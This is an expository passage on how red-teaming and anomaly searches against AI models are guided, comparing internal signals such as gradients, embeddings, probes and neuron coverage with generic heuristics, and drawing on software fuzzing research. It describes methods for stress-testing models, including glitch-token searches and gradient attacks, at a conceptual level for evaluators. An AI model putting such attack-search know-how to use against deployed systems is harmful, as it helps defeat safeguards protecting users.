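# Guiding red-teaming and anomaly search: the target model's internal signals or generic heuristics

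## The search loop and the signals that can guide it

Red-teaming means deliberately looking for failures in an AI system before users or attackers run into them. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term as any structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that AI red teams often search for inputs that induce undesirable behaviour. In anomaly search, a related practice, the tester has no list of expected failures and looks for inputs on which a model behaves oddly, or for odd inputs and replies in the traffic of a model already in use.

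A chatbot accepts far more prompts than anyone could try, so testers have to choose among them, and they miss any failure that their chosen prompts don't trigger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red-teaming as effective at identifying vulnerabilities but notes that red teams sometimes miss them. What they miss depends partly on how they decide what to try next. They can use measurements taken inside the model, or rules of thumb that are the same for any model, such as trying something unlike the last attempt.

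### The loop

In nearly every search of this kind, the tester proposes an input, runs the target model (the model under test) on it, scores the result, keeps or discards the input, and uses the inputs kept so far to propose the next one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve published defences for language models and, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most adaptive attacks as a similar four-step loop. The proposals can come from a calculation on the model's internals, a second language model trained by reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm that mutates earlier prompts, or a person.

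Engineers who test self-driving cars and aircraft software had already put the loop into mathematical form. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) starts from the naive method of trying random disturbances until something fails, which can take impossibly long when failures are rare. The tester therefore defines a cost function c(x), which is lower the closer a disturbance x brings the system to failing, and counts x as a failure when c(x) drops below a threshold ε. For a collision-avoidance system, c(x) can be the smallest distance between two aircraft during the simulated flight. Unlike a plain pass or fail, c(x) distinguishes near misses from wide ones, so the search can move towards the near misses.

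The cost function is an example of a *guidance signal*, the quantity a search uses to decide which input to try or keep next. This signal often differs from the test that determines whether a failure has occurred, as in the following case.

### A chatbot that cannot repeat some words

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers often build the vocabulary from different data than they use to train the model, so some tokens rarely appear in training. A model asked to repeat one of these "glitch tokens" may produce something else. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 among the current models that still have them.

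In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) ran the repetition test on 49,575 tokens of OLMo, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The model failed on 191 of them, or one in 260. Land and Bartolo then tested whether a search using much less computation would have found the same failures. The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token. In models built like OLMo, the embeddings of tokens that never appear in training tend to shrink towards zero or stay at a low starting value. Land and Bartolo ranked the tokens by this signal and looked only at the most suspicious 2%. Those 993 tokens contained 175 of the 191 failures, compared with about four expected in a random sample of the same size.

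Guidance enters this search at the ranking step. The candidates are all there from the start, and the signal merely puts them in order. It can also enter earlier, in proposing. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, begin with a single token t₀ and measure how undecided the model is at the point where it ought to repeat it. Their measure is entropy, H(t) = −Σ P(v) log P(v), where P(v) is the probability the model gives to each possible next token v. Entropy is low when one token takes nearly all the probability and high when many share it. The method then takes the 32 tokens whose embeddings lie nearest to t₀ and estimates the entropy of each without running the model on it:

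H(t) ≈ H(t₀) + ∇H(t₀) · (e(t) − e(t₀))

Here e(t) is the embedding of token t, and ∇H(t₀) is the gradient, the rate at which entropy changes as the embedding of t₀ changes. The search measures the actual entropy for the eight tokens with the highest estimates, and the token with the highest measured entropy becomes the next starting point. The estimate is accurate only near t₀, so the search moves in short steps.

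Across ten models, the first 2,000 tokens that this method picked included 980 glitch tokens on average. Land and Bartolo's embedding signal found 886, and GlitchHunter, which looks for clusters of embeddings, found 93. All three methods use the model's internals, so that fact alone predicts very little about how many glitch tokens a method will find. The ranking can also change with the number of tokens picked. On Llama-3.1-8B, the embedding signal had found more glitch tokens than this method after 1,000 picks (664 to 568) but fewer after 2,000 (935 to 1,164).

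The value of guidance also depends on the test. Tang and colleagues require a model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. On that stricter test, 17% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary fails, as does 12% of Qwen3.8-27B's. At a 17% failure rate, a tester who picks tokens at random finds a failure about every sixth try, and a shortlist of 2% of the vocabulary could hold at most an eighth of the failures, even if every token on it failed.

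### The basic signals

*Activations* are the numbers a network's internal units produce on a given input. For example, one unit in an image classifier might output 0.1 for most photographs and 8 for any with whiskers. A *gradient* is how fast a chosen output, or a loss (a measure of how far the output is from a desired one), changes as each part of the input changes. If brightening one pixel raises the score for "cat" more than brightening its neighbour does, the gradient is larger at the first pixel.

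An *attribution* is a score for how much each part of the input, or each internal unit, contributed to an output. When a spam filter flags an email, for example, the word "lottery" might get a high score and "the" a score of zero. A *probe* is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict something from activations. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, imagine a probe trained to predict from a chatbot's activations whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If the probe fails, that is evidence that the chatbot does not tailor its answers to the user's politics.

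*Uncertainty* measures how unsure the target model is of its output. A common choice is one minus the highest class probability, so a classifier that gives "cat" 0.55 and "dog" 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.45. Entropy is another measure. *Coverage* is the share of some set that the tests so far have exercised. The set could be a list of languages, the branches in a program or the units in a network. Testing four languages from a list of ten gives 40% coverage. *Novelty* is how much an input or reply differs from earlier ones. After fifty questions about cooking, a question about tax law scores high. A *judge* is a language model that scores transcripts for a specified behaviour, such as by rating a reply's flattery from 0 to 1.

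### Two questions in one phrase

People who ask whether a search should use internal signals or generic heuristics are usually asking two questions. The first is whether the signal is read from inside the model, from its output, or from the input alone. The second is whether the signal guides the search toward a failure someone has named or only toward whatever is new. The answers are independent, and every combination exists.

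| Where the signal is read | Aims at a named failure | Seeks only what is new |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the model | Gradient of a loss that falls as a forbidden reply becomes more likely | Neuron coverage: keep inputs that activate units no earlier test activated |
| From the output | A judge's score for flattery | Keep prompts whose replies differ most from earlier replies |
| From the input alone | In a hunt for glitch tokens, random tokens minus common English words | Pick the prompt whose wording is farthest from those already tried |

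The top row lists *internal signals*, the middle row *output signals*, and the bottom row *generic heuristics*, which are rules for choosing inputs without using anything specific to the target model, including random choice. The entry about English words is a real baseline, which *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) describes as drawing half the vocabulary at random and then dropping the common words, because an earlier look at the data suggested they are never glitch tokens. This rule targets a particular failure but uses no measurements of the target model.

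Most of the confusion comes from two cells, those for neuron coverage and judge scores. Neuron coverage is computed from the network's internals but does not measure failure. A judge's score depends entirely on the target model's output and requires no access to internals. Comparing a gradient attack with novelty-seeking prompts changes both whether the signal uses internals and whether it is based on failures, so the result cannot show which difference mattered. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) avoids this problem in long audit conversations by holding the search procedure fixed and changing only whether a probe, a judge or random choice ranks the candidates.

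Using uncertainty to guide the search assumes that mistakes are more common where the model is uncertain, and whether that is true depends on the kind of mistake. Uncertainty doesn't fit the columns well, because high entropy is neither a particular failure nor a form of novelty.

### What access each signal needs

Under *black-box access*, a tester can send inputs and read outputs. *White-box access* adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. *Grey-box access* falls between the two, but usage varies. Casper and colleagues classify access to token probabilities as grey-box, while Nasr and colleagues count it as one kind of black-box access and define a stricter kind in which testers receive only generated text.

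Gradients require white-box access. Probes and neuron coverage require activations, which some grey-box arrangements supply, and the embedding signal for glitch tokens requires part of the weights. Measuring uncertainty requires the output probabilities. A tester who sees only text can only estimate it, by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. Attribution is possible with white-box or black-box access, since a black-box tester can delete parts of an input and watch the output change, though Casper and colleagues warn that such explanations are frequently misleading. Judges, novelty of prompts or replies, and coverage of topics or languages require only text. A tester who can't get a closed model's gradients can also use an open model's gradients to compute an attack, then try it on the closed model.

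In practice, whoever grants access to the target model often makes the choice between internal signals and generic heuristics. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of the most advanced models often get only black-box access, with days rather than weeks to use it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to fill this gap, from black-box access with minimal information about the model to white-box access with comprehensive information.

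Researchers disagree about how much a black-box tester loses. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are stronger and more efficient, and that testers without access to internals must rely on heuristics to find relevant inputs. Drawing on the Microsoft red team's work on more than 100 products, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) found in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. The two positions are closer than they sound. Gradients work best on images, where a search can adjust pixels directly, and Casper and colleagues grant that some black-box methods are competitive against language models. Microsoft's team mostly attacks whole products, where the model is one of several components and a gradient through it gives no information about the others.

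### What concentration costs

A guided search concentrates its tests where the signal's value is high. If failures cluster there, it finds far more of them per test than random testing would. It tests for failures elsewhere less often than random testing would, and perhaps not at all. A signal's *blind spot* is a class of failures that it never leads the search to.

For OLMo, about one in six tokens on the shortlist failed. The shortlist missed 16 failures among the other 48,582 tokens, or about one in 3,000. These misses were due more to the shortlist's length than to a blind spot, since a longer shortlist would eventually have included them. Land and Bartolo could count them only because they tested the whole vocabulary, and nobody can test every prompt a chatbot might receive.

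*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of a true blind spot. Suppose a classifier's training pictures show only black dogs, and cats that are white or brown. Colour separates the two classes perfectly, so the classifier may learn only colour. If it does, it will label a white dog a cat with high confidence. A tester who checks the least confident predictions first will get to the white dogs last, and would have done better to pick pictures at random. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead group inputs by their features and the model's confidence, then sample more heavily from groups where errors have turned up while still sampling the others. They note that no method will beat blind search if the available features can't distinguish the failures from everything else.

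Methods built to find a failure also tend to converge on a single one, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). Corso and colleagues mention the usual remedy, which is to add a coverage term to the cost function that rewards the search for exploring new regions. The drawback is that the search then tests some inputs only because they are new, and most new inputs are harmless.

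Using several signals helps to the extent that they miss different things. For example, Casper and colleagues note that many black-box attacks on language models read as ordinary sentences, while gradient searches excel at producing strings that look like gibberish to a person and that a human tester or a black-box search would be very unlikely to find.

Random sampling doesn't systematically miss any kind of failure within its pool, but it finds failures only at their base rate, about one per 260 tests in the OLMo vocabulary. Someone also has to choose the pool. A vocabulary is already a complete list, but there is no such list of chatbot prompts, and nearly all random strings of characters would be noise. Even an unguided test of a chatbot therefore starts from someone's idea of what a prompt looks like.

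## Starting from a random baseline: what software fuzzing found

Software testers have compared random with guided search for decades. Crashes are easy to recognise, which often isn't true of the failures AI red teams look for, so software testers can count what each method finds. *Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes, hangs and other misbehaviour. The name comes from Barton Miller, who with Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So fed streams of random characters to nearly 90 Unix utilities in a study published in 1990. The characters crashed between a quarter and a third of the programs on every version of Unix they tried. The study used no information about the programs' code, so its result is a natural baseline for methods that do.

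### How coverage feedback improves on random input

Purely random input works badly for testing programs that expect a specific format. Suppose a program rejects any file that doesn't begin with the letters DATA. Each byte can take 256 values, so a random file passes the check about once in 4.3 billion (256⁴) tries, and random testing almost never reaches a bug in the code that runs after the check.

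Most modern fuzzers get past such checks with *coverage guidance*. The best known is American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which, according to *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, popularised lightweight coverage feedback. AFL++ is its community-maintained successor. Both track *edges*, the jumps from one block of a program's code to the next, such as the two ways out of an "if" statement. The loop goes as follows:

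1. The tester supplies a few sample files, called seeds, which form the starting corpus. A tool adds small pieces of code to the target program to record which edges each run takes.
2. The fuzzer picks a file from the corpus and decides how many altered copies to make. Fuzzing researchers call this number the file's energy.
3. It makes each copy by random mutation, for instance by flipping a bit, overwriting a byte or deleting a block.
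4. It runs the program on each copy. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the copy for the tester.
5. If the run took an edge that no earlier run had taken, or took a known edge many more times, the copy joins the corpus. Otherwise the fuzzer discards it. Then the loop returns to step 2.

The mutations are still random, and the feedback only determines which results the fuzzer keeps, but this can greatly reduce the number of tests it needs. If the program checks the letters of DATA one after another, each correct letter leads to a new edge. A fuzzer that overwrites one of the four bytes at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance on each test of getting the next letter right (one in four for the position, one in 256 for the value). It keeps the file when it does, so it needs about 4,100 tests on average to get all four.

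If the program compares all four bytes at once, a partly correct file takes no new edge, and the odds of passing the check go back to one in billions. AFL++ can split such comparisons into single bytes. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) describes an alternative that takes more computation, called white-box fuzzing. It analyses the program and uses a constraint solver to enumerate interesting paths through it. For this check, a solver could work out the letters directly from the condition.

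Edge coverage, like neuron coverage, is an internal signal that rewards only novelty. *NEUZZ* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2018) explains why fuzzers use it anyway. A pass-or-fail result gives a search almost no indication of whether it is getting closer to a bug. Far more inputs reach new edges than trigger bugs, so coverage is easier to increase.

### Steering towards chosen code

Testers often care about one piece of code, such as the lines a programmer changed yesterday. *Directed* fuzzing aims at a location the tester picks. AFLGo, an early directed fuzzer built on AFL, keeps AFL's loop but changes how it assigns energy. It estimates how far each file's run was from the target code, counted in steps through the program's map of calls and jumps, and makes more copies of the files whose runs came closer.

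Directed fuzzers get much less feedback than ordinary ones, which count any new edge as progress. *Locus* (2025) notes that directed fuzzers face a huge search space and sparse rewards. Distance can also be misleading, because in the single-step version of the DATA check, a file with three correct letters is exactly as far from the code behind the check as a file with none. If the tester has picked the wrong location, the fuzzer spends most of its effort in a part of the program where there is nothing to find.

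### NEUZZ and its re-test

Neither AFL nor AFLGo can calculate which bytes to change. A gradient would supply that information, but an ordinary program has no useful gradient because most small changes to a file leave the program on the same path, and a few send it abruptly down another. Dongdong She and colleagues tried to get around this with NEUZZ, a fuzzer that trains a smooth approximation of the program and follows its gradient.

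NEUZZ starts with a run of AFL, which produces a collection of files and a record of the edges the program takes on each one. It trains a neural network, called a surrogate, on these records to predict which edges the program will take from a file's bytes, padded to a fixed length. Because the network is smooth, NEUZZ can compute gradients, which measure how strongly each byte affects the prediction for an edge. It mutates the bytes with the largest gradients, runs the real program on the resulting files, and retrains the network on behaviour the network predicted wrongly.

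She and colleagues illustrate the idea with a program that computes 3^(a+b) from two inputs and has a bug when the result lies between 1 and 2. That happens only when a + b is between 0 and about 0.63. AFL has found inputs on either side of this range, but random mutation rarely lands inside it. The surrogate learns from the inputs on both sides and replaces the abrupt change between them with a slope, so a search that follows the slope passes through the range that triggers the bug.

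In 24-hour runs on ten real programs, averaging about 47,500 lines of code, She and colleagues compared NEUZZ with ten other fuzzers. They reported that NEUZZ achieved three times as much edge coverage as any of the others and found 31 previously unknown bugs.

Five years later, Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) compared these gradient-guided fuzzers with AFL, AFL++ and HavocMAB, which learns during a run which random mutations to favour. The tests covered 23 programs and took more than 11 CPU-years. The gradient-guided fuzzers covered less code and found fewer bugs, and Nicolae and colleagues attributed the earlier results to outdated or incorrect experimental practices. They also rebuilt NEUZZ as a custom mutator, a component that plugs into an existing fuzzer, to see how much of the problem lay in the original code. The rebuilt version did better than the original, but almost always worse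 than standard fuzzers.

Part of the explanation is that the surrogate is least accurate at branches, where the search most depends on it. Changing one byte there can switch the program to another path, but the network approximates that sudden change with a smooth curve. The network also fails to capture rare edges. If one file in 1,000 takes an edge, a network that always predicts "not taken" is right 99.9% of the time but has no useful gradient for that edge. A high prediction score therefore didn't lead to better coverage.

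Edges that no file has ever taken are a worse problem. They are absent from the training data, so the surrogate has no prediction for them that the search could try to increase, yet they are the edges a coverage-guided fuzzer is meant to find. In the 3^(a+b) example, the missing branch happened to lie between two known ones, but a new edge in a real program may not.

In *When Revisiting is Wrong!*, NEUZZ's designers (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024) reject the re-test. They list four faults in its software, including a program crash and errors in collecting the training data and the results. They also object that the training data were noisy. In their own rerun on four programs, NEUZZ outperformed AFL when the two ran at equal speed.

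If they are right about the faults, the re-test understates NEUZZ's performance. Even so, four programs are too few to support a general claim of tripled coverage, and AFL is a weaker baseline than AFL++. The missing edges would also limit any implementation of the method. NEUZZ may well beat AFL on some programs, but a general advantage over standard fuzzers remains unproven.

### What a guided test costs

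Comparing fuzzers at equal speed leaves out the time needed to train a surrogate and compute its gradients. In practice, AFL would use that time to run more tests.

Guidance that makes each test more likely to find a bug can still reduce the number of bugs found per hour if it slows testing too much. Suppose a random fuzzer runs 1,000 tests a second, or 3.6 million an hour, and one test in 900,000 finds a bug. It finds four bugs an hour. A guided fuzzer whose tests are five times as likely to find a bug but take 20 times as long runs 180,000 tests an hour and finds one bug, a quarter as many.

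In *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (2014), Böhme and Paul worked out, for an idealised case, how slow a guided test can be before random testing overtakes it. They divide a program's possible inputs into k groups, such that either every input in a group fails or none does. An ideal systematic tester tries exactly one input from each group. Each of its tests takes c times as long as a random test. *Confidence*, written x, is the share of all possible inputs that lie in groups already tested.

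The ideal tester reaches confidence x after about xk tests, which take as long as cxk random ones. A random tester wastes some tests on groups it has already visited. After n random tests, a group that holds a share p of the inputs is still untested with a probability of about e^(−np), so it adds p·e^(−np) to the expected untested share. That product is never larger than 1/(en), whatever the value of p. Over all k groups, the untested share is therefore at most k/(en), and it falls to 1 − x within k/(e(1 − x)) tests. On average, random testing gets there first whenever

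c > 1 / (e·x·(1 − x))

For 90% confidence, the limit is about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, even a perfect systematic method must take less than 41 milliseconds per test. Real methods must be faster still, because they can only approximate the groups, so they test some groups twice and miss others.

The limit is much looser when the aim is to find rare failures. Böhme and Paul derive a second bound for that case, which depends on the size of the smallest failing group. If there are 1,000 groups and the only failing one holds a millionth of the inputs, their formula implies that an ideal systematic test could take roughly 1,000 times as long as a random one before random testing matched it. Slow guidance can therefore be worthwhile, but only if failures are rare and the signal separates them from everything else.

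Running more tests also has limits. Google has fuzzed its own software and open-source projects since 2016, on more than 25,000 machines, and by 2020 had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in other projects. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how much additional machines would help, using more than four CPU-years of data from AFL and LibFuzzer, another coverage-guided fuzzer, on nearly 300 programs. They simulated the extra machines by rescaling the recorded times, assuming that twice the machines would run twice the inputs per minute with no loss to coordination.

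Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs again. But each additional new bug found within the same time required multiplying the number of machines. Suppose Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, then uses 100 times as many and finds five new critical bugs in a month. According to Böhme and Falk, if it fixed those and increased the number of machines another 100 times, it could expect to find at most five more.

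A toy example shows how this can happen. If the easiest bug turns up once in 1,000 tests, the next once in 2,000, the next once in 4,000 and so on, doubling the number of tests finds roughly one more bug. A guidance signal that only makes a fuzzer twice as fast has the same effect as doubling the machines, so it also finds about one more bug. To do better, a signal has to make the rare bugs more likely to turn up in any given test.

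### Language models that read the code

Computing guidance once, before fuzzing starts, can avoid much of the overhead on each test. Several methods from 2025 take roughly this approach. A language model reads the program's source code, and a directed fuzzer uses the result while running at close to its normal speed.

*Attention Distance* (2025) keeps AFLGo but replaces its measure of distance. A small language model, tuned for the task, reads the program and gives each statement an attention weight, which reflects how much the model draws on that statement. The method converts these weights into distances. The modified fuzzer reproduced vulnerabilities much more efficiently than AFL, the original AFLGo and two later directed fuzzers, WindRanger and DAFL. The comparison with the original AFLGo is the most informative because the two differ only in the guidance signal.

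*Beyond Imprecise Distance Metrics* (2025) uses a language model to predict the call stack at the target, the chain of functions active when the program reaches it. The fuzzer then gives more energy to files whose runs overlap with that chain. This addresses a weakness of plain distance, which can favour a file whose run comes close to the target by a route that never reaches it.

*Locus* deals with the sparse rewards directly by having an AI agent write intermediate conditions for the program to satisfy on the way to the target. For a bug deep in an image decoder, one condition might be that the program has accepted the file's header. Many other methods have a language model write the test inputs, so the model has to reason all the way from the target back to the bytes of a file. *Locus* requires less reasoning from the model and treats the conditions as best-effort guidance. A wrong condition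 wastes tests, but it can't produce a false crash, because the fuzzer still runs the real program.

In all three methods, the target location is already fixed, and the model helps the fuzzer reach it. Reproducing a known vulnerability is good evidence that a signal helps a fuzzer reach a given location, but weaker evidence that it helps find unknown bugs, which Böhme and Falk found take more computing power to find.

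### Which fuzzer is better?

A comparison of two fuzzers can easily mislead, because the result can depend heavily on the starting seed and the length of the run. AFLFast, a variant of AFL, found more than 1,000 crashes in the program nm when it started from an empty seed. From a small non-empty seed, it found 24 and AFL found 23. On the program gif2png, AFLFast had found nearly 40 crashes after 13 hours and AFL none, but after 24 hours AFLFast had found 52 and AFL 39.

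In *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation*, Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2022) confirmed that fuzzer rankings depend substantially on the chosen programs and seeds. Two runs of the same fuzzer on the same program can also give different results by chance. A credible comparison therefore needs repeated long runs on many programs, with the seeds stated and a statistical test of the difference.

It also needs something to count. Many researchers count covered code instead of bugs, because bugs are rare and hard to tell apart. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) tested whether coverage is a good substitute. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours for each combination. The runs generated 341,595 bug reports, which automatic grouping and two engineers reduced to 235 distinct bugs.

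As a fuzzer covered more of a program, it also found more bugs, with an average correlation of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when Böhme and colleagues ranked the ten fuzzers by coverage and then by bugs, the two rankings agreed only moderately, at 0.50. These results are compatible because coverage and bugs both rise during any run, which produces a high correlation regardless of which fuzzer is ahead. A fuzzer reached most of the code it would cover in 23 hours within the first 15 minutes, and it could go on finding bugs in code it had already covered.

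*In Bugs We Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up by Madadi, Lee and colleagues, questioned this apparent evidence against coverage by testing whether bug counts rank fuzzers consistently across different sets of programs. They repeatedly split a set of test programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and measured how well the rankings agreed. They used the earlier data, from Google's FuzzBench platform, and new runs on Magma, a collection of programs into which researchers had reinserted 138 known bugs.

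| Ranking on one half, compared with ranking on the other | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage with coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs with bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage with bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage predicted the bug ranking on unseen programs better than bug counts did. On Magma, where bugs are more plentiful, the two predicted it about equally well. Much of the disagreement that Böhme and colleagues found may therefore be noise in the bug counts. When each half had only one program, the FuzzBench bug rankings agreed at 0.07, close to no agreement. Even coverage rankings agreed at only 0.64 with four programs in each half, which is another reason to be cautious about the four-program defence of NEUZZ.

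Coverage is not a fair measure of every kind of guidance. A directed fuzzer may work well while covering very little code, so a more suitable measure is the time it takes to trigger a bug at the chosen location.

### Where the analogy with neural networks breaks

A program has discrete branches, and an input either takes a given branch or doesn't. A typical neural network performs much the same calculations on every input, so it has no obvious equivalent of a branch, and researchers have to decide what to count instead. A language model also can't pick out the parts of a network that look suspicious by reading its weights, as it can with source code.

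Neural networks are easier to search in another respect. They are smooth enough to have gradients of their own, so a tester with white-box access doesn't need a surrogate. The rounded-off corners and missing edges that hampered NEUZZ came from its surrogate, so NEUZZ's poor results in the re-test are weak evidence against gradient attacks on AI models. Text brings back part of the difficulty, because a prompt consists of separate tokens and a search can't move smoothly from one to the next.

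Failures are also easier to detect when fuzzing software than when red-teaming a chatbot. A crash is unambiguous, and fuzzers catch bugs that would otherwise pass silently by using sanitizers, tools that insert checks into a program so that, for instance, an illegal memory access stops it. A chatbot doesn't stop running when it flatters a user or gives dangerous advice. Someone has to judge the reply, and a search guided by the judge's scores can find replies that the judge scored wrongly instead of real failures.

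Guidance also slows testing relatively little when the target is a chatbot. If choosing the next input takes an extra 50 milliseconds, a fuzzer whose tests take one millisecond will need 51 times as long for each test. Testing a chatbot that needs five seconds to reply will take only 1% longer, so a signal that improves the choice of prompts even slightly can be worth using.

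## Choosing a coverage measure: neurons or inputs

Code coverage is of little use for testing a neural network. In *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), a single random input reached 100% code coverage for most of the systems tested. One alternative is to count how many of the network's neurons (its individual computing units) the tests activate. Another is to measure how much the test inputs differ from one another, without using the target model.

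### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test. For a test set T and a network with N neurons,

NCov(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / N

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x. Take a network with three neurons and a threshold of 0:

| Test input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Coverage so far |
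|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 2/3 |

Input 3 adds nothing to coverage, even if the network gets it wrong. Coverage also depends on the threshold. At 0.75, final coverage would be 1/3, because only neuron A ever exceeds that value.

DeepXplore uses this measure to guide a search. It avoids the need for correct labels by testing several networks trained for the same task. If one network classifies a picture as a car and the others classify it as a face, at least one of them is wrong. The search starts from a picture that all the networks put in the same class c. It picks one network j and one neuron n that no test has activated yet, then changes the picture to increase

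Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and the sum runs over every network except j. Raising the sum while lowering F_j(x)[c] moves network j away from class c and keeps the others there. The term f_n(x) is the output of the chosen neuron, and raising it increases coverage. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Each step follows the gradient of the whole expression, within limits that keep the picture realistic, such as changing only its brightness. The search stops when the networks disagree.

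Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 15 networks, including image classifiers, malware detectors and self-driving systems, and found thousands of errors. One driving network correctly turned left on a photograph of a road but turned right, into the guard rail, on a slightly darker version. On a laptop, DeepXplore took about a second on average to find an input that exposed an error. Its inputs also reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs.

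These results don't show how much coverage contributed. The disagreement part of the formula steers the search toward failures, while the coverage part only steers it toward something new. Pei and colleagues warn that high coverage alone may not produce many errors. Relying on disagreement also means the search can't detect a mistake that all the networks make.

### Finer measures

Later measures describe each neuron's behaviour in more detail. *Multisection coverage* divides the range of outputs a neuron produced on the training data into, say, 1,000 intervals and counts how many the tests reach. *Boundary coverage* counts outputs above or below that range, and *strong activation coverage* counts only those above it. *Top-k coverage* counts the neurons that were ever among the k most active in their layer. *Layer-wise covariance* measures how much the neurons in a layer vary together across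 the test set.

*Surprise adequacy* is a score for how much an input's activations differ from those of the training data. *Surprise coverage* divides the range of these scores into intervals and counts how many the tests reach. A test set full of highly unusual inputs would therefore score lower than one that ranges from familiar to highly unusual.

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) takes a simpler approach, applying the loop of a coverage-guided fuzzer to neural networks. It mutates an input at random, for instance by adding noise to an image, and records the resulting activations as a list of numbers. If that list is more than a chosen distance L from every earlier list, the input joins the corpus. Almost any change to an input alters the activations a little, so L has to be large enough to exclude trivial changes. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results using the activations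 of the last layer or the one before it.

TensorFuzz's developers tested it on a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which they had deliberately built with a badly written loss function that could cause numerical errors. The classifier was 98% accurate, and no image in MNIST triggered an error, but TensorFuzz quickly found inputs that did. A numerical error is as easy to recognise as a crash, so this was an unusually favourable case for fuzzing a neural network.

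### Why high neuron coverage means little

The basic measure approaches 100% too quickly. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding by Sun and colleagues that 25 random MNIST images activated close to 100% of a classifier's neurons. If each neuron activated on a fifth of all images, for instance, the chance that none of 25 random images would activate a given neuron is 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%. Expected coverage would then be 99.6%, so those 25 images would score almost the same as a test set of 25,000.

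A stricter coverage measure would fix the saturation but leave a deeper problem. Coverage works best when inputs that exercise the same part of a system tend to fail together, as in Böhme and Paul's idealised groups. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* that adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to make a network fail, break this assumption. Two images can look identical to a person and activate much the same neurons, yet the network may classify only one of them correctly.

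Adversarial inputs also made the coverage measures look better than they were. Designers of new measures mostly validated them by showing that adversarial inputs increased coverage. But Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite two studies that used only natural inputs and found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified inputs.

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that retraining networks on inputs that raised coverage didn't make the networks more robust to adversarial attacks. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) added a term rewarding higher neuron coverage to existing attacks. The resulting test sets exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and were more biased towards particular classes.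 Because they steered the search with coverage, their result is stronger evidence against using it as a guidance signal than a missing correlation would be.

### Measuring the spread of the inputs

A tester who ignores the target's neurons needs some other way to say how varied a test set is. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used *geometric diversity*. They describe each image by a list of numbers, called features, and stack the lists as the rows of a matrix V. The diversity of the set S is then

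G(S) = det(V Vᵀ)

This determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two images whose feature lists have length 1 and lie at an angle θ, V Vᵀ has 1s on its diagonal and cos θ elsewhere, so

G = 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ

G is 1 when the two images are at 90 degrees and have nothing in common. It falls to about 0.03 at 10 degrees, when they are nearly the same, and to 0 when they are identical. One duplicate reduces the score of a whole set to 0, however varied the other images are, so duplicates have to be removed first.

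The features come from VGG-16, a separate network trained on millions of labelled photographs. Geometric diversity is therefore a generic heuristic with respect to the target model, but it depends on a neural network that misses some differences between images. If VGG-16 produces the same features for two images, Aghababaeyan and colleagues delete one as redundant, even though the target model might classify the two differently.

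### A direct comparison

Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared geometric diversity with seven neuron-based measures. They tested six combinations of dataset and network, using five network designs and four image datasets: MNIST (digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes), CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) and SVHN (house numbers). For each combination, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and checked whether the sets that scored higher on a measure also revealed more faults.

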